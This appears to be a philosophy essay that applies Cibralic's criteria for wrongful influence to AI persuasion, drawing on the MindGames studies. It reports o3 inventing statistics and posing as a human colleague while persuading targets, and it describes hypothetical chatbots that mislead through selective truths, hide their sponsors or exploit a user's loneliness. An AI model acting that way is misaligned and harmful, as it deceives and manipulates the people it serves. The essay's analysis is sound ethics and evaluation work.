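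The injustice is hard to identify. With the human Iago, Klenk points to negligence about Othello's reasons. But negligence is a failure to take care, and it is unclear whether a machine without intentions could be negligent. Klenk would do better to rely on his other suggestion, that Othello was entitled to the truth, because a machine's output can frustrate that entitlement whatever the machine is like. His account would then depend on what people are entitled to, which Gibert also leaves open.

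Cibralic reaches a similar conclusion more directly, because her two criteria don't refer to intentions. An observer can often apply both without deciding whether the speaker has a mind. They therefore suit a system whose intentions are in doubt, although she doesn't make this claim. Her article on influence, which appeared before her textbook *Machine Agency*, doesn't consider whether a machine can be a speaker.

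Other parts of her account are harder to apply to AI. Her reasons against lying that concern the liar's character make sense only if the speaker has a character that can be flawed, while those that concern harm to the hearer apply whatever produced the falsehood. Her exceptions, such as the undercover officials, also depend on what the speaker is trying to achieve, so for a system without goals of its own, a similar excuse would have to come from the goals of the people who built or deployed it.

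### Is manipulation always a pro tanto wrong?

Suppose an interrogator manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is hidden. Few people think this is wrong on balance. If manipulation is a pro tanto wrong, it still counts against the act, so the interrogator should prefer an honest method that would work as well. If manipulation is only presumptively wrong, the presumption may not hold in such a case, and then the interrogator has no reason to prefer honesty. Marcia Baron combines the two views. She holds that trickery and playing on emotions may not be wrong at all in games and drama, but that manipulation elsewhere is usually wrong to some degree, even if other considerations can outweigh this.

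In a 1996 paper, Noggle set out to show why all manipulative action is blameworthy. Shlomo Cohen took the opposite extreme in a 2025 book, arguing that manipulation isn't even typically bad. He counts as manipulation much of the tact that makes social life bearable, such as calming someone's insecurities without giving them reasons. De Marco and Davies, in *Manipulation* (2026), introduce an exchange between Noggle and Cohen in the Journal of Practical Ethics, with commentaries by four other philosophers due in March 2027.

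Part of this dispute comes from how broadly each side uses the word "manipulation". This matters for Cibralic because the option she seems to prefer counts nearly all identity deception as manipulation. As a definition includes more acts that are harmless, it becomes harder to maintain that every one of them needs an excuse. Her option is compatible with Baron's view and with either of the simpler ones.

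Her case of the undercover officials resembles one of Gibert's, in which a negotiator exploits a hostage taker's fragile masculinity to get him to surrender. Gibert notes that nobody owes the hostage taker an apology afterwards, and infers that nobody wronged him. Parmer replies that nobody owes him an apology for locking him up either, though locking people up is ordinarily wrong and needs a justification. He suggests that the hostage taker has forfeited his claim to better treatment. That suggestion is less convincing for Cibralic's extremists, some of whom may only have joined an online community. Officials who lie to them would need to justify the deception by the harm it prevents.

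### Can truthful argument wrong someone?

Cibralic says she is less concerned about where information comes from if it is true and not misleading. Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*, argue that persuading someone with good reasons, openly stated, can still wrong them. They count persuasion as rational only if the persuader changes someone's attitude solely by giving them reasons, the person changes it because they recognise those reasons, and the persuader intends all of this. A reason must be a fact that really counts in favour of the attitude, so lies, bribes and threats don't qualify.

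They then list features that make other kinds of influence wrong, such as interfering with autonomy, inducing mistakes or treating someone as less than an equal, and look for cases of rational persuasion that share them. In the simplest case, Daphne knows that a shop is closed but wants Charles to think it is open. She truthfully tells him that it normally opens at this hour, that today is a weekday and that nobody has mentioned a closure. By Cibralic's standard, this is clearly wrong because the information misleads Charles.

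Their second case comes from Claudia Mills, the philosopher who supplied some of Cibralic's reasons against lying. A politician talks to conservative workers about jobs and leaves out his support for gay rights. He then talks to a gay and lesbian group about that support and leaves out his planned cuts to AIDS research. Mills finds this acceptable, since no speech can cover everything. Mitchell and Douglas reply that he is choosing what will win votes, not what each audience cares about most, and that his listeners may wrongly assume he has nothing important to say on the subjects he avoids.

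Most voters expect candidates to be selective, so the listeners at a rally may be less misled than this suggests. But online, a campaign can also choose its audience to suit the message, and Mitchell argues in a separate article that such targeting can mislead even when every argument is sound. The evidence that targeting changes elections is mixed. Mitchell and Douglas cite a study of Facebook advertisements before the 2018 midterm elections in Texas. The advertisements had almost no overall effect on turnout, but those about abortion raised it among women in competitive districts by 1.86 percentage points. By Cibralic's standard, such targeting is wrong only if selective disclosure counts as misleading.

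Their remaining case is the most serious challenge to Cibralic's account, because nobody in it is misled. Bertha is pregnant and unsure whether to have an abortion. Alice, who is only an acquaintance, hears about it and presses her with honest, relevant arguments. Mitchell and Douglas say that Alice lacks standing, meaning that it isn't her place to persuade Bertha this way. She may crowd out Bertha's own thinking by speaking too soon, and she implies that Bertha can't work the matter out for herself. Arguing after Bertha has decided would be even more disrespectful.

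Lady Russell's standing is also open to complaint. As a close friend she had more right than Alice to give advice, but Anne was already engaged when Lady Russell talked her out of the marriage. Cibralic mentions their relationship but doesn't make it a criterion. Because she says only that she is *less* concerned about true information, she could accept that Alice does a minor wrong without giving up her general position.

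Accepting standing as a criterion for political campaigns would be a bigger problem for Cibralic, because a critic could then say that foreigners lack the standing to argue about another country's election. That position would be stricter than Ohlin's, which accepts open argument from abroad, and it would bring back the boundary between citizens and foreigners that Cibralic wanted to keep out of her criteria.

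## What the account implies for chatbots and personalised persuasion

Cibralic appears to have published nothing on AI persuasion since 2025 beyond the two MindGames papers. Both report psychology experiments on what a persuader needs to understand about other people. Neither addresses when AI persuasion is wrong, although *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* mentions in passing that persuasive models have "concerning dual uses". According to her CV, she commented on Tae Wan Kim's "Why AI chatbots should practice deceit less than humans" at a workshop in March 2023, but the CV lists no published version of her comments. The judgements below about chatbots therefore apply her criteria for influence campaigns to cases she hasn't discussed.

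### The MindGames task

Theory of mind is the ability to understand behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires. Psychologists often test it by asking someone to predict what a character in a story will do. MindGames was designed to test planning theory of mind, the ability to use a causal understanding of another person's beliefs and desires to plan how to change them.

In the game, a persuader and a target chat about three proposals on a subject such as AI policy or school lunches. Each proposal raises, lowers or has no effect on each of three attributes, which makes nine facts. The persuader knows all nine and the target knows five. The target initially prefers one proposal and would choose a second one if it knew everything. It will choose the third, the persuader's favourite, only if it learns two particular facts without learning certain others, so a persuader who reveals everything loses.

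The researchers calculated how often a persuader would win by luck. If two facts help, two do damage and the persuader reveals facts at random *n* times, the chance of winning is (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]. The first factor is the chance of avoiding both damaging facts, and the bracketed factor is the chance of then revealing both helpful ones. The chance of winning peaks at about 7.5%, with six disclosures.

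The persuader can see what the target knows and values in the REVEALED condition, but has to ask in the HIDDEN condition. The target in the first study was a simple program that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and accepted whatever the persuader told it. The 124 human persuaders won 29% of HIDDEN games and 22% of REVEALED games. OpenAI's model o1-preview won 78% of REVEALED games but did no better than chance in HIDDEN ones, mainly because it seldom asked the target what it knew and valued. It won 80% of HIDDEN games in a version that made it choose on each turn between asking and disclosing, though the researchers ran only 20 of these.

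### o3 against a bot and against people

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* repeated the test with a later OpenAI model, o3, and added two experiments with human targets. The second experiment had 152 participants, and the targets played characters with assigned values. The third had 79 participants, and the targets kept their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey. The table shows how often persuaders won, with the number of games in brackets.

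| Target | Condition | o3 | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | HIDDEN | 6% (about 200) | 29% (202) |
| Rational bot | REVEALED | 65% (about 200) | 22% (199) |
| People with assigned values | HIDDEN | 51% (43) | 34% (44) |
| People with assigned values | REVEALED | 66% (35) | 35% (62) |
| People with their own values | HIDDEN | 43% (23) | 37% (57) |
| People with their own values | REVEALED | 94% (18) | 54% (48) |

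With human targets, o3's lead over human persuaders was statistically significant only in the REVEALED condition. The samples are small because the researchers discarded every game in which the target's first choice didn't match their values, including more than half of the games in the third experiment. When they included those games, o3's lead in that experiment was also significant in the HIDDEN condition.

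The model could fail against the bot and succeed with people because people often say what they want without being asked. In the HIDDEN games of the second experiment, o3 asked an average of 0.4 questions per game but disclosed 4.4 facts, compared with 1.9 for human persuaders. People also respond to things the bot ignores. The information o3 gave in those games would have won over the bot only 2% of the time. Part of this gap has an innocent explanation, since the bot stuck with its first choice when two proposals tied, while people may have been willing to give way. But o3 also used rhetoric, arguing in one game that tight safety controls often hide problems.

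o3 changed people's choices without showing that it could read their minds and find their weak spots. These results undermine a common picture of how a manipulator works, but Cibralic's two central criteria would still apply to o3.

o3 dates from April 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced it, so its 6% score says little about what current systems can do. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compare newer models, but on political persuasion, which doesn't require a model to discover what its target thinks.

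### True statements and a second-best choice

MindGames persuaders win by disclosing information selectively, and in the first study the rules prevented them from reporting anything false. An invented example with the same structure shows what this means for Cibralic's account. A customer choosing between three broadband plans cares equally about a faster connection (x) and a lower bill (y), but doesn't care whether the plan includes television (z). The provider uses its chatbot to sell television, so the chatbot favours plan A.

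| Plan | Speed (x) | Bill (y) | Television (z) | Value at first | Value after two facts | Value with all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1, unknown | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | +1, unknown | +1, unknown | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | +1 | −1, unknown | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The customer counts anything unknown as zero, so they initially prefer plan C. The chatbot tells them that A is also faster and that C would raise their bill. Both statements are true, and the customer switches to A. Plan B is just as fast and would lower the bill, but the chatbot doesn't mention it.

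Each of the chatbot's statements is true, but its choice of facts gives the customer the false impression that A is the best plan. Cibralic doesn't say whether her requirement that information not mislead covers such cases.

The answer most plausibly depends on what the customer can reasonably expect. On a provider's website, people expect a sales pitch and know they should ask about the other plans. If the same chatbot calls itself a comparison service, its silence about B implies that B isn't worth considering, which misleads the customer just as a false statement would. The bot in MindGames can't distinguish these cases because it infers nothing from what the persuader leaves out.

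On Cibralic's account, influence can harm autonomy even when the outcome is good, so the fact that A is worth more to the customer than C isn't a full defence of the chatbot. This benefit does make the case less serious than one in which the customer ends up worse off.

Tarsney, in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, argues for holding AI-generated content to stricter standards than we apply to people. He counts a statement as manipulative if it leads people away from choices they would endorse in better conditions, roughly with more information and time to think. The chatbot seems to fail this test even on the provider's own website, because the customer would choose plan B with all the facts. There is some reason to be stricter with a chatbot here, since a salesman may forget a plan or run out of time, while a chatbot with access to the price list can quickly compare all three.

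### Bots that pass for people

A chatbot that claims to be human is practising speaker-identity deception. On Cibralic's account, how much this matters depends on how far the lie impairs the hearer's decision-making capacity. Suppose a bot joins an online debate about rent control and says it has been a landlord for twenty years. Readers will treat its stories as first-hand evidence, which they are not. If the same bot argues from published figures, readers can check the argument whoever wrote it. By her test, the first case is much more clearly wrong than the second.

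Many bots don't identify themselves as bots. The MindGames researchers told participants only afterwards whether they had been chatting with a person or a machine, and the instructions referred to "the other player". o3 opened one conversation by saying it had "dug into the full impact notes", as a human colleague might. The researchers had ethics approval and debriefed everyone, but a company that gives its customer-service bot a human first name may never tell customers that it is a bot. Cibralic's reasoning about Reddit and Facebook implies that this silence deceives people when they expect to be talking to a person. That expectation will probably weaken as bots become more common, so the same silence could deceive fewer people in a few years.

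### Undisclosed sponsors

A chatbot can be clearly labelled as a machine and still mislead people about whose interests it serves. Suppose someone asks an assistant which painkiller to take, and it recommends a brand whose manufacturer has paid for the recommendation. The user knows the answer comes from AI, but not that it is advertising. Cibralic's example of the gun lobbyist applies here, because the user can't take the sponsor's interest into account. The AI label may even make the problem worse if users assume machines are neutral.

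Cibralic's criterion needs some adjustment to cover chatbots. She writes about who the speaker is, but one company may develop a chatbot, another may offer it to the public and a third may pay to influence its answers. The natural solution is to count anyone who shapes the message for their own ends as part of the speaker. Hiding a sponsor then counts as speaker-identity deception whenever users expect independent advice. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) study this kind of danger in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, where models use emotional manipulation to steer people seeking practical or personal advice toward hidden incentives.

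### False claims

Information quality is the easiest of Cibralic's criteria to apply to AI. Her objection to false information doesn't depend on motive, so it covers a model's errors as well as lies.

The published MindGames transcripts contain several claims that o3 apparently invented. The scenarios state only whether a proposal raises, lowers or doesn't change something. Yet in one game about ocean energy, o3 wrote that 2% of a project's revenue would pay for restoring kelp beds and coral. In another, it wrote that analysts expected coastal incomes to rise by about 12% in five years. Both targets chose o3's proposal. The paper doesn't examine these claims, so their effect on o3's success is unknown. They would fail Cibralic's standard whether or not they persuaded anyone.

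Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) provide much stronger evidence on this in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. In three experiments with 76,977 participants, they tested 19 models on 707 political issues and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made. Extra training for persuasiveness increased the models' effect by up to 51%, and different prompts by up to 27%. Where these methods made models more persuasive, they also tended to make the models' claims less accurate.

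*How do AI models persuade?*, the UK AI Security Institute's account of its study, describes the goal as understanding what makes conversational AI persuasive. The findings on accuracy matter more for Cibralic's purposes. Being persuasive doesn't make a model's influence impermissible, but relying on false claims counts against it. The study also makes it harder for developers to call such claims accidental, because a company that trains a model to be more persuasive now has good reason to expect more of them and should check for them before release.

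### Messages fitted to a person

Personalisation can be helpful. If a chatbot learns that someone cares about animal welfare and tells them how each lunch menu affects animals, it is giving them reasons that matter to them. Personalisation can also exploit people. Suppose a betting company's chatbot learns that a user gambles when lonely, and sends them a bonus offer late on a Saturday night. The offer is genuine and carries the company's name.

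Cibralic's criteria of speaker-identity deception and information quality don't count against the betting company, but the definition of manipulation she borrows from Susser and colleagues does, provided the user doesn't realise why the offer came when it did. Her test of decision-making capacity might too, but she states it only for cases where speakers deceive people about who is speaking. To deal with personalised persuasion, she would also have to apply the test to speakers who are honest about their identity, because otherwise a company could satisfy both of her central criteria while exploiting its customers' worst moments.

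How the company obtained the information may matter too. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026) describes a research framework by Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz that separates how a system gathers personal information, what kind it gathers and how it tailors messages. A user who tells a chatbot that they want a cheaper phone has invited advice about cheap phones, but a user who mentions being lonely while asking for a recipe hasn't invited anyone to use that fact.

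It is uncertain how much personalisation adds to a message's effect. Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation mattered less than training and prompting. In MindGames, o3's success rate with people who kept their own values rose from 43% to 94% when it was given their survey answers. But the higher figure comes from 18 games, and the difference is no longer significant when the researchers include the games they had discarded. Even if tailored messages work only slightly better, the betting company would still be trying to take advantage of someone's loneliness.

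### When covert persuasion fails

Suppose one chatbot covertly argues against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject comes up, but hardly changes anyone's mind. Another first tells people that it wants to persuade them, and changes many minds in a single conversation.

On the definition Cibralic borrows, the covert chatbot is trying to manipulate people and the open one isn't, at least if it also tells the truth. The covert chatbot's influence is harder to justify but has a much smaller effect, so judging the two by persuasiveness alone would wrongly rank the open one as worse.

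Cibralic thinks the undercover officials in her example are arguably justified in deceiving violent extremists, because they couldn't achieve their aim honestly. The extremists would refuse to talk to anyone who openly tried to persuade them. Governments and companies can use the same excuse when people would refuse to talk to an open persuader, but not when open persuasion would work at least as well as deception.

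Anyone testing AI systems for manipulation should therefore measure how often a model tries to manipulate people separately from how often it succeeds. A model that often invents deadlines to hurry users is behaving badly even if most users ignore them. Cibralic's criteria apply to the attempt, while the success rate helps show how much harm it does. A change of opinion isn't necessarily harmful, since people may have learned something. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes a benchmark meant to distinguish beneficial from harmful influence.

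### One system talking to millions

Cibralic doesn't think scale is wrong in itself. AI makes that view harder to defend, because a chatbot can produce far more material than a human campaigner and can talk to each person privately.

Olejnik (2026), in *Weaponising AI*, expects AI to change politics more through the volume of plausible, authoritative-sounding information it can produce than through psychological profiling. This volume can affect a person's ability to judge even when much of the information is true. A voter can look up one statistic in an evening but not fifty, and may end up trusting the side that supplied the most. Cibralic's capacity test could account for this if she extended it beyond lies about identity.

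A single chatbot that talks to millions of people separately raises a further problem, because nobody outside each chat knows what it said. Opponents can't answer it and journalists can't check it, as they could with a television advertisement. People are also used to hearing from many speakers with different biases. If one friend leaves out the case against a policy, another may supply it, but not if both get their information from the same chatbot. Even if a chatbot changed the mind of only one user in a hundred, it would change 500,000 minds among 50 million users.

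Cibralic could accept all this and still deny that scale is wrong in itself. Secrecy and a lack of competing voices would also be troubling in a town of a thousand people who all relied on one adviser. Her case against disinformation already depends partly on numbers, because a society loses its common facts only when many people believe falsehoods. But she couldn't judge each message in isolation. A selective but truthful argument may be harmless from one campaigner among hundreds but distort an election when one system repeats it privately to most voters, and her two central criteria would treat both cases alike.
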